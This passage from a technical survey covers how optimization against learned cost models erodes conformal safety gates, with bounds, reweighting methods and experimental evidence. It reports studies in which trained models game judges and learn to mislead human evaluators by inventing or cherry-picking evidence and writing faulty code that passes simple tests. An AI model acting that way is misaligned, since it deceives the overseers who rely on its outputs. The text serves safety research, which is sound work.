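The probability is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^N, which is 1% for one sample, 14.9% at N = 16 and 63.4% at N = 100. The gate can't prevent this increase, because every candidate has already passed it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same expression, with the probability of a particular response in place of 1%, to bound how far best-of-N sampling can move a policy from its reference.

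The arithmetic is the same when the objective is low learned cost. Suppose the cost model has a blind spot and assigns its lowest costs to the harmful 1% of actions. A system that draws N actions and executes the one with the lowest cost then does harm with probability 1 − 0.99^N. Lowering λ to make the gate stricter doesn't help, because it removes the harmless actions first, which have higher costs than the harmful ones.

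A better cost model delays the problem. Suppose the model gives nine in ten harmful actions higher costs than any harmless action, though still below λ, leaving only 0.1% of all actions in the blind spot. Choosing the lower-cost of two samples then cuts the violation rate from 1% to about 0.2%, because the harmful actions with higher costs are almost never selected. The rate is back to 1% at N = 10, and it rises to 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. The developer can draw ten times as many samples before reaching the same violation rate, but a test at N = 2 would have shown only an improvement.

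These figures assume that harmful actions reach the very top of the ranking. If the objective were unrelated to harm, the violation rate would stay at 1% for every N. If harmful actions always scored worst on it, the rate would be 0.01^N, practically zero from N = 3 on. Average measures of how well a cost model ranks actions can't show which case applies, because a blind spot containing one action in a thousand barely changes them.

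### How far the risk can move

Two general bounds limit the damage when the new policy is fixed before calibration and the environment doesn't react. Write R_π(λ) for the violation rate of π behind a gate with threshold λ. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$|R_{\pi}(\lambda)-R_{\pi_0}(\lambda)|\le \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0),$$

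where the distance compares the contexts and actions that the two policies produce. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove this for any bounded loss, with the distance multiplied by the loss's range. The inequality holds at every λ, so it holds at the calibrated one, and the expected violation rate of the new policy is at most α + TV. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) has the same form and also covers high-probability guarantees: a shift of at most ρ in total variation weakens the guarantee by at most ρ.

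The other bound uses the likelihood ratio, the new policy's probability of an action divided by the reference policy's. If this ratio is at most B for every action, then each harmful action becomes at most B times as likely, so

$$R_{\pi}(\lambda)\le B\,R_{\pi_0}(\lambda),$$

and the expected violation rate is at most Bα. For whole episodes, B has to bound the ratio for the complete sequence of actions, which is a product. Twenty actions with a ratio of 1.2 each give a ratio of about 38.

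Best-of-N sampling shows how different the two bounds can be. Its likelihood ratio is at most N, because an action can be selected only if it is one of the N draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a formula for the total variation distance of best-of-N sampling. The table applies both bounds to the example with 1% harmful actions.

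| N | Violation rate in the example | Total variation bound | Likelihood-ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 48.2% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 78.9% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 95.5% | 100% |

The total variation bound adds the largest change in any event's probability to the original violation rate. At N = 2, the event that changes most is a score in the top half, whose probability rises from 50% to 75%, so the bound adds 25 percentage points, as if the whole increase were harm. The likelihood-ratio bound multiplies the original rate instead, so it is much tighter for rare harms, and here it is almost exact while N is small.

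The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, can give a tighter bound than total variation. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses it to bound the loss of coverage in conformal prediction, and notes that it is often much smaller than total variation. For a gate, we only need to compare how often each policy produces a harmful action with a cost below each threshold. In the example, the largest gap is 13.9 percentage points at N = 16, which gives the correct figure of 14.9%. But measuring this gap requires harm labels for the new policy's actions, whereas the likelihood ratio can be computed from the two policies alone.

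Developers usually limit a third quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio under the new policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that standard training subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward so that the policy doesn't drift far from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Because the divergence is an average of logarithms, it can stay small while rare actions become much more common. Mroueh shows that best-of-N sampling has a divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. At N = 16 this bound is only about 1.8, yet the violation rate in the example is fifteen times the original.

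Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derive a more general total variation bound, which doesn't require the examples to be independent or the calibration examples to share a distribution. Let Z be the whole sequence of n + 1 examples, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with calibration example i and the new example swapped. The developer gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. The loss of coverage is then at most

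$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(Z,Z^{i})}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}.$$

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two examples doesn't change the joint distribution, so the bound is zero. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary conformal method. For independent examples, the distance between the two sequences can be almost twice the distance between the two individual examples, so this bound can be looser than the direct one above.

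Farinhas and colleagues extended the weighted method from coverage to other losses and called the result nonexchangeable conformal risk control. In their tests on synthetic data with a tolerance of 0.2, ordinary conformal risk control had an average loss of 0.246 when the data changed abruptly and 0.225 when they drifted gradually. Weighting each example 1% less than the next more recent one lowered the averages to 0.196 and 0.182.

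This weighting works for drift because recent examples resemble the next one. It doesn't help a developer who has just replaced the policy, because every calibration example came from π₀ and all are equally far from π. The developer can shrink the bound only by lowering all the weights together, which makes the threshold stricter until no threshold passes and the gate has to stop everything. A useful repair has to give more weight to the actions that the new policy makes more likely, which requires knowing the likelihood ratios.

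### Actions the reference policy never takes

The likelihood ratio is infinite for an action that π₀ never takes. Without a further assumption, no method can bound the harm of a policy that often takes such an action. The proof compares two worlds that produce the same data.

Let b be an action that π₀ never takes. The harmless world and the harmful world are identical except that b never causes harm in the first and always causes harm in the second. The learned cost is the same fixed function in both.

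1. The calibration set comes from π₀, so it never contains b. Its distribution is therefore the same in both worlds.
2. A calibration method uses only the calibration set, the learned cost and the policies. It therefore makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, in both worlds.
3. Let q be the probability that the resulting system executes b, averaged over calibration sets. In the harmful world, the expected violation rate is at least q.
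4. If the method's guarantee holds in every world, q is at most α. Since q is the same in both worlds, the method must also restrict b to a probability of α in the harmless world.

The argument holds for any n, so more calibration data from π₀ can't help. A method can avoid b almost entirely, but to certify a policy that takes b more often than α, the developer needs labels for b itself or an assumption that links b to observed actions, such as that similar actions cause similar harm. Trusting the learned cost on b is also such an assumption.

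A language model gives every reply some probability, so strictly speaking the probability of b can't be zero, but it can be so low that the difference doesn't matter in practice. Suppose b occurs in one episode in 1,000 under the old policy and in half of episodes under the new one. The likelihood ratio for b is then 500, but a calibration set of 492 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no example of b to reweight.

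Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a related limit on reward in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They assume a reward model with average squared error ε² on responses from the reference policy π₀. To compare an algorithm with a better policy, they define C as the average ratio of a response's likelihood under the better policy to its likelihood under π₀, taken over the better policy's responses. For any algorithm, there are cases where the result falls short of the better policy by at least ¼√(Cε²). If ε² = 0.01 and C = 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25, on a scale where the maximum reward can be as low as 1. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average under π₀ and still be a poor guide to responses that π₀ seldom produces.

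### Evidence from reward models

The bounds and examples show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The largest body of evidence concerns overoptimization of learned rewards, in which the score keeps improving while the quality it should measure gets worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the proxies. With both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, then fell. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward.

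Later work shows the same pattern in other setups. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling gets worse once N passes a critical value. On grade-school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's score stayed high. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of such selection methods. However, Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm whose performance doesn't degrade as N grows, because it limits how strongly it favours high scores.

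More preference data raises the best achievable gain slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a formula in which this gain grows with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, sampling up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. According to the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Doubling the useful KL divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, so a developer can easily add optimization pressure faster than labels.

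Reinforcement learning against a language-model judge shows the same divergence. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a judge that scored each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this training judge and a stronger judge both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift a judge's curve up or down but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises.

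Scoring each training step on a random subset of the criteria, so that no single criterion was a constant target, reduced the damage. The science score still fell by 16 to 18 points after its peak. The reward on the training task stayed above 90% throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the decline.

These experiments measured average quality, using a stronger model as a stand-in for the ground truth. They confirm that optimization finds errors in a learned score, but they don't measure the violation rate with a calibrated gate in place. They also show why testing a cost model on recorded behaviour isn't enough. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 systems for scoring robot behaviour, treats a system's agreement with human labels on fixed recordings as a separate measurement from its performance under a search for inputs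 that it scores wrongly.

### Evidence from calibrated systems

Fine-tuning doesn't always measurably damage calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and then tested its confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.097 to 0.103. A difference at least this large would arise by chance 38% of the time, so despite the title, the experiment doesn't establish a loss of calibration. The training may have been too weak to reveal one, since the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training began.

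Zhou and Wang found clearer failures when they changed the mix of cases between calibration and testing. Besides the uncorrected thresholds described above, they tested certified ones, which should keep the error rate among accepted inputs within the tolerance in at least 90% of trials. They created six synthetic groups of data with different error rates and score distributions. With certified thresholds, the error rate exceeded the tolerance in at most 1% of trials when calibration and test data came from all six groups, but in 9% to 30% of trials when calibration used three groups and testing used the other three.

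Results on real data were mixed. For detectors of AI-generated images, testing on images from three unseen generators raised the failure rate from zero to between 2% and 6%, still within the 10% that the guarantee allows. For detectors that identify faulty machines by sound, one certified method's failure rate rose from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% with three of the four scores tested.

Failures were concentrated in the hardest groups. In the image test with a tolerance of 20%, one certified threshold never failed when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it contained all three. Calibrating each group separately and using the strictest threshold prevented most failures in the synthetic test, but at a tolerance of 10% it cut the share of accepted inputs from 62% to 2%. Nobody optimized the inputs against the detectors in these tests,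 but an optimized policy could shift the mix toward the hardest cases more systematically if those are the cases where harmful actions look safe.

Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, report a milder result. Their system monitors a pretrained policy and warns of failures a chosen time in advance. If calibration and test episodes are exchangeable, the rate of failures without a warning stays below a chosen limit. They tested the method in simulations that included a walking humanoid and a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they broke exchangeability, the rate of missed failures showed "relatively graceful degradation". This is evidence that a conformal threshold can tolerate some departure from exchangeability. But the policy was trained before the system was added, so training put no pressure on it to fail in ways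 that the warning score would miss.

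## Testing the finished policy on fresh samples, and where the harm labels come from

The most direct repair is to stop optimizing, draw new actions from the finished policy π, have people label them, and calibrate or test again. Each calibration example then consists of a context like those in deployment, an action from π, and a label. The next deployed example arises in the same way, so all the examples are independent draws from one distribution and therefore exchangeable. The conformal proof holds again with π in place of π₀, however strongly the developer optimized π and even though training used the same cost model as the gate.

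The developer has to freeze π before drawing the samples. Training on the failures found in the test produces a new policy, which needs new samples. The contexts must also stay stable, so fresh testing doesn't protect against attackers who change their emails after the release. Recalibration restores the bound but not the gate's usefulness. If optimization has filled the low-cost region with harmful actions, the new threshold will stop almost every action.

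### The price in samples

For a single frozen policy, the test is a matter of counting. If the violation rate were above p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent samples would be below (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer needs this to be at most δ, so

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

The table gives the smallest n for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), including tests that tolerate a few violations.

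| Rate to certify | Violations allowed | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 299 |
| 1% | 1 | 473 |
| 1% | 2 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |
| 1%, for each of 20 candidate policies | 0 | 597 |

The conformal formula needs only 99 clean samples for a tolerance of 1%, but its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The last row divides the 5% error probability among 20 candidates, leaving 0.25% for each, so testing all of them takes 11,940 labels. A developer who uses other data to pick one candidate before drawing the test samples needs only 299 labels.

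These are the smallest tests that can certify a policy, and a good policy can easily fail them. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, gets through 299 samples without a violation only 22% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, it passes 74% of the time. A developer whose policy has a violation rate only slightly below the tolerance needs a much larger test that allows some violations.

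Fresh testing causes little harm when someone can judge an action without carrying it out. For example, a chatbot's answers can go to a labeller instead of a user. But the harm from a drug dose, a bank transfer or a manoeuvre in traffic may be clear only afterwards, so the test itself can cause harm. Testing a policy that is harmful 1% of the time on 2,995 episodes will cause about 30 harmful episodes. Simulators and sandboxes avoid this, but the bound then covers the simulator's contexts, and extending it to the real world requires a further assumption.

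### HC-RLHF: a test built into training

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues built such a test into the training of language models. Their method, HC-RLHF (High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback), uses the Seldonian framework. In this framework, the user sets a limit on unwanted behaviour and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return an acceptable solution with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the data distribution. Prinster and colleagues trace the approach to 2015 work on policy improvement that used concentration inequalities (bounds on how far a sample average can stray from the true average).

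In HC-RLHF the limit is on the average learned cost, E[C] ≤ τ, and the algorithm has four steps.

1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set. In the larger experiment, the safety set held 4,000 prompts and the training set 72,000.
2. It trains a policy for high reward under a deliberately pessimistic limit: the average cost plus K standard deviations must be at most τ. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this, as in Safe RLHF. With 128 answers per batch, 4,000 safety prompts and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.5.
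3. The trained policy answers the m safety prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. From their mean C̄ and standard deviation s, the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound,
$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$
where t is a quantile of Student's t distribution.
4. If U ≤ τ, it releases the policy. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

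The second step is pessimistic because training checks the limit repeatedly on the same data, so a policy can satisfy it by luck. This pessimism makes the candidate more likely to pass, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it. An unsafe policy, one whose true average is above τ, is released only if the bound U is at or below τ. U is then below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds however the policy was optimized, because the safety prompts weren't used in training.

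The framework counts "No Solution Found" as safe, so the guarantee limits how often a run releases an unsafe policy, not the share of released policies that are unsafe. If a developer's training always produces unsafe candidates, at most 10% of runs will release a policy at δ = 0.1, but every released policy will be unsafe.

The t-based bound is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed. For costs with a known range, Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need that assumption but gives a loose bound when harms are rare. If none of 299 samples with 0-or-1 labels is harmful, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.1% on the harm rate at 95% confidence, while the exact binomial bound is 1%.

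To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and met the limit on a large held-out set. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would rule out failure rates above about 9.5%, just under the 10% that δ allows. But the safety test rejected none of the candidates, so the experiment gives no evidence that it catches unsafe ones. In a second experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, they lowered τ from 0 to −12 in five steps and trained once at each. HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. On 100 unseen prompts, a GPT-4-class judge found HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times.

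None of these experiments measured a violation rate with human labels. The bound covers only the average learned cost on prompts like those in the safety set. The zero point of that cost is also arbitrary, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. A cost model with a different zero point could fit the rankings equally well but make a passing policy fail.

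Rankings are also weak evidence that an answer is acceptable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that an automatic filter rated the preferred answer unsafe in 82.2% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of the same kind. Annotators had marked the safer of two answers, and often both were harmful. A cost model trained on absolute labels avoids this problem. Pandit and colleagues trained one that agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time, though an 8% error rate is still large compared with a 1% tolerance.

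### The gap between labelled and true harm

A developer can run the same kind of test on harm labels instead of learned costs, and the bound then covers the rate of labelled harm. A truly harmful action is either labelled harmful or labelled safe, so

$$P_\pi(\text{harmful})\ \le\ P_\pi(\text{labelled harmful})\;+\;P_\pi(\text{harmful but labelled safe}).$$

The fresh test bounds the first term on the right. More samples tighten that bound but do not affect the second term. Both terms are probabilities under the new policy π, and optimization pushes them in different directions because training penalizes only the harm that the labels catch, and the harm they miss may increase the policy's reward.

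Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect on grade-school mathematics, where the right answers are known. Wang trained small language models with reinforcement learning, using a larger model as the judge. Wang gave the judge the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and used its confidence as the reward. With a half-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of test answers that the judge labelled wrong fell from 43% to 9%, while the share that were actually wrong rose from 67% to 75%. By the inequality above, wrong answers labelled correct made up at least 24% of all test answers before training and at least 66% after it.

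A stronger judge accepted a smaller share of wrong answers, but that share still rose. For the same policy, it rose from 27% to 86% with the 3-billion-parameter judge and from 16% to 47% with a 7-billion-parameter one. With the larger judge, the policy's accuracy began and ended at 33%. When Wang instead rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for truly correct answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, and no judge produced a comparable gain. The smaller policy didn't measurably improve even with this reward, so the judge alone can't explain its flat accuracy.

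Auditing a policy with a second, stronger judge may not be safe. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against judges that reason before giving a score. A more capable model, which had supplied the judges' training labels but didn't score the policies during training, rated the trained policies' answers highly. Inspection showed that the policies had learned a style of answer that deceived this model and also an unrelated judge.

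People can be misled in the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to check answers about long passages and ten to check programs, using models from before and after ordinary training on human feedback. In one of the two question-answering setups, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. The figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other setup, and by about 18 percentage points for programs. The correctness of the models' work barely changed. The trained models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to try.

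Wen and colleagues measured correctness, not harm, and used deliberately short time limits. Their gold labels for the passages came from people without a time limit. This suggests that auditors need more time, better tools or more expertise than the people whose approval the policy learned to win.

### Audits and noisy labels

An audit has to include answers that were labelled safe, because any missed harm is among them. If careful auditors recheck 299 randomly chosen answers with a "safe" label and find none harmful, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of such answers are harmful, and true harm exceeds labelled harm by at most one percentage point. But if the same auditors had instead checked 299 answers drawn at random from the whole output and found none harmful, they would have shown with the same confidence that at most 1% of all answers are harmful, without needing the original labels.

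Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out when cheap labels do help. Their test combines a small set of human labels with a large set of labels from a model. The human labels serve to estimate the model's catch rate c, the share of failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate f, the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. A true failure rate of α then corresponds to a flagged rate of

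$$\alpha' = f+(c-f)\,\alpha .$$

The policy passes if its flagged rate is below α′ by a margin that allows for the sampling error in both sets. For c = 90%, f = 10% and α = 5%, α′ is 14%, so the flagged rate must be below 14% by at least that margin.

Feng, Shen and colleagues also derive the condition under which this test is more likely to pass a good policy than a test on the human labels alone. For a tolerance of 25% and a true failure rate of 20%, a model that catches 90% of failures needs a false-alarm rate below about 11%. For a tolerance of 1% and a true failure rate of 0.5%, it needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%. The model's labels are therefore usually less useful for rare harms than they appear. The bound on wrongful certification is only approximate, because the theorem adds an error term that shrinks as the samples grow, although the abstract describes the bound as holding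 at finite sample sizes. They warn that the approximation may be poor for rare failures.

The human labels must come from the new policy's answers. In the example above, the developer might have measured the 90% catch rate before optimization, after which it fell to 20%. A policy that gives harmful answers 30% of the time would then trigger flags on 13% of its answers, which is under the 14% limit before the margin. The same requirement applies to *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), whose judge searches the web for evidence when its verdict is uncertain and passes the case to a person if the verdict remains uncertain. The paper's bound on the error rate among the judge's own verdicts assumes that the calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution.

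Whether noisy labels break a guarantee can depend on the kind of noise. In 2022, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* left open whether conformal risk control tolerates noisy labels. Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, studied a related method, which selects promising candidates while limiting the share of bad ones among those it selects. When they added noise that made the calibration outcomes look better than they were, that share exceeded its limit. When the noise averaged zero, the limit held, but the method found over 20% fewer good candidates.

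Harm labels should behave similarly. If 1% of actions are harmful and labellers get one in ten wrong at random, 10.8% of the actions carry a harmful label. Random errors like these aren't dangerous, but they prevent the developer from certifying a safe policy. The dangerous errors are harmful actions that labellers consistently mistake for safe ones, and optimization pushes the policy toward those actions.

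Some of the disagreement among labellers comes from people drawing the line in different places, rather than from error. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that 27.5% of the prompts in a public safety dataset changed between harmful and harmless when people relabelled them. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the examples in another dataset. Such datasets contain many borderline cases, so disagreement may be less common in ordinary use.

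### Harm that nobody can observe

For some harms even a perfect auditor would have nothing to label. A treatment harms a patient, in one common sense, if the patient would have done better without it. Each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, so nobody ever sees both outcomes. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, nevertheless bound the rate of this kind of harm. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. Their policy decides from a person's characteristics X whether to treat, and satisfies

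$$P\big(\text{the policy treats the person, and } Y(1)<Y(0)\big)\le\alpha .$$

This is a guarantee in expectation, over both the calibration data and the new person.

The data come from a randomized experiment. A person whom the treatment would harm has a bad outcome if treated and a good outcome if not. Jin and Egami therefore count every treated person with a bad outcome, and every untreated person with a good one, as possibly harmed. This proxy label includes many people whom the treatment would not harm, but it never misses anyone whom it would, so the dangerous term in the inequality above, harm labelled safe, is zero.

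A model trained on separate data gives each person a score s(X), with lower scores for people who seem likely to gain much at little risk. For a new person, the method computes

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{possibly harmed calibration people with } s(X_i)\le s(X_{\text{new}})\}}{1+n},$$

where n is the number of people in the calibration set, and treats the person if p ≤ α. This is the conformal risk control formula again, with possible harm as the loss and the score as the threshold. The proof imagines the same calculation with true harm in place of the proxy. That version would be valid by exchangeability, and when the new person is someone the treatment would harm, the p that Jin and Egami compute is at least as large. The real rule is therefore at least as cautious in the cases that matter. A poor score doesn't invalidate the bound, though it means that fewer people benefit.

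Counting possible harm could make the rule far too cautious, so Jin and Egami choose which group in the experiment to count from. They applied the method to a study in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards, which 27.4% of these people reached, compared with 10.0% of those who had a neutral conversation. Based on the treated group alone, up to 72.6% of people could have been harmed. The untreated group gives a limit of 10.0%, since only people who would have had a good outcome without the treatment can end up worse off from it. For each kind of person, the method calibrates on whichever group the model predicts will give the lower limit.

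With a harm tolerance of 2.5%, the version designed to maximize the average outcome assigned treatment to 605 of the 667 people in the test set. A deliberately cautious estimate put its harm rate at 2.47%, compared with 3.92% for treating everyone. The estimated share of good outcomes was 25.4%, compared with 27.4% for treating everyone and 10.0% for treating no one. The harm estimate has a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points, which is too large to confirm that the rate is below 2.5%, so the assurance comes from the theorem. In simulations, where each person's outcomes with and without treatment are known, the method kept harm within a 10% tolerance, while three alternatives exceeded it. One of them assumed that people who do well with treatment also tend to do well without it, which was false in the simulated data.

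The experiment has to assign people to treatment at random, including some whom it may harm, so collecting the data still puts people at risk. The same data can then support many treatment rules, because they include both treated and untreated people of every kind. The simplest version assumes that everyone had an even chance of treatment. If the chances differed but are known, Jin and Egami weight the calibration examples to correct for the difference, and the bound still holds at any sample size.

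## Reweighting old data to judge a new policy

Testing a new policy π on fresh data requires new labels, and collecting them can cause harm. The developer already has n labelled examples from the reference policy π₀. Their mix of actions differs from the mix π would produce, but a developer who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it by counting some examples more than others.

The medical assistant from earlier recommended a dose in 10% of its replies before training and in 50% afterwards. Among 1,000 of its old replies, about 100 recommend a dose, and 10 of those are harmful. A dose recommendation is now five times as likely, so each one counts as five examples. A referral is 5/9 as likely, so each one counts as 5/9. The weighted harm rate is (10 × 5)/(100 × 5 + 900 × 5/9) = 5%, which is the new policy's violation rate at the old threshold.

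### Weighted calibration

Statisticians use the term covariate shift for a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes the same. For a policy, the input is a context together with an action, and the outcome is the harm label. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed how to calibrate prediction intervals under such a shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the method to any monotone loss in their paper on conformal risk control. Each example's weight is its likelihood ratio,

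$$w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)},$$

and the threshold becomes

$$\hat\lambda=\max\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iL_i(\lambda)+w_{n+1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i+w_{n+1}}\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

The new example has its own weight, wₙ₊₁. Its label is not yet known, so we assign it the worst possible loss, 1. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule.

The gate can compute the new example's weight before a proposed action is executed. The threshold therefore varies from one action to the next, and it is stricter for actions the new policy favours more. A developer who prefers a single threshold can use the largest possible weight every time, which only makes the gate more cautious.

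Only the step that used exchangeability changes from the earlier three-step proof. Suppose we know that one old reply and one new reply consist of a dose recommendation and a referral, but not which is which. The probability that the old policy gives the referral and the new one gives the dose recommendation is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The reverse has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The dose recommendation is therefore the new reply with probability 0.45/0.50 = 90%, which matches the calculation from the weights, 5/(5 + 5/9) = 90%. In general, given the unordered collection of n + 1 examples, the new one is example i with probability wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. If the threshold depends only on the collection, the new example's expected loss is then a weighted average of the losses at that threshold.

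The correction can make the gate much stricter. With a tolerance of 1%, the ordinary rule lets the old assistant's gate pass nine of the harmful dose recommendations in the calibration set. The weighted rule lets the new assistant's gate pass only one, because (5 × 1 + 5)/1,005 is just under 1% and (5 × 2 + 5)/1,005 is about 1.5%. An action that π₀ never takes has infinite weight, so the fraction equals 1 and the gate stops it. This agrees with the earlier proof that no method can certify such actions from π₀'s data alone.

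Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They calibrated intervals meant to contain the true noise level 90% of the time, then tested them on data resampled to favour low sound frequencies and high values of one measure of the airflow over the wing. Over 5,000 random splits, the ordinary intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time and the weighted ones 90.8%.

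### Why policy shift is a favourable case

In most applications nobody knows the likelihood ratio. A hospital that wants to use another hospital's data, for example, has to estimate how the two groups of patients differ. But a developer who changes a policy has both the old policy and the new one, and can compute the probability that each gives to any action. As Prinster and colleagues point out, the developer knows these probabilities exactly, even without knowing how the world will respond to an action.

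The distribution of contexts, p(x), is unknown, but it cancels:

$$\frac{p(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)}{p(x)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

In an episode with many steps, the probabilities of tool responses and user replies cancel in the same way, so the episode's weight is the product of the ratios for the agent's actions.

Reweighting works only if the update changes neither the distribution of contexts nor how the world responds to a given action. The developer also needs the probabilities with which π₀ chose its actions in deployment. Language models often run with a setting that discards unlikely words, so a reply can have probability zero in deployment even though the model's raw output gives it a small positive probability.

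If the contexts shift too, the developer has to estimate that part of the weight. Feng and colleagues, who built the CORA gate for phone agents, describe a way to do this when people start using different apps. Each app's weight is its share of recent unlabelled steps divided by its share of the calibration steps, clipped to a fixed range. They treat this as an extra precaution and do not claim it restores the exact guarantee.

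### Effective sample size

A few heavily weighted examples can dominate a weighted average, so 1,000 old examples may carry as little information as a few dozen new ones. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for this, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\ \approx\ \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

The approximation holds because the weights average 1 under π₀. In the wing-section test, coverage varied more from split to split for the weighted method under shift than for the ordinary method without shift. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only n_eff calibration points, the spread was almost the same, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

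Under best-of-N sampling, the effective size falls quickly as N grows. An action that scores higher than a fraction u of π₀'s actions has weight N·u^(N−1), so the top action has weight N. Mroueh's formula for the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies, implies that the mean squared weight is N²/(2N − 1). The table applies this to 1,000 calibration examples. The fourth column gives the top action's share of the total weight when that action is the new example. The last column gives the number of old examples needed to certify a 5% tolerance for every action, even if none of the examples is harmful.

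| N | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size | Largest share for the new example | Examples needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
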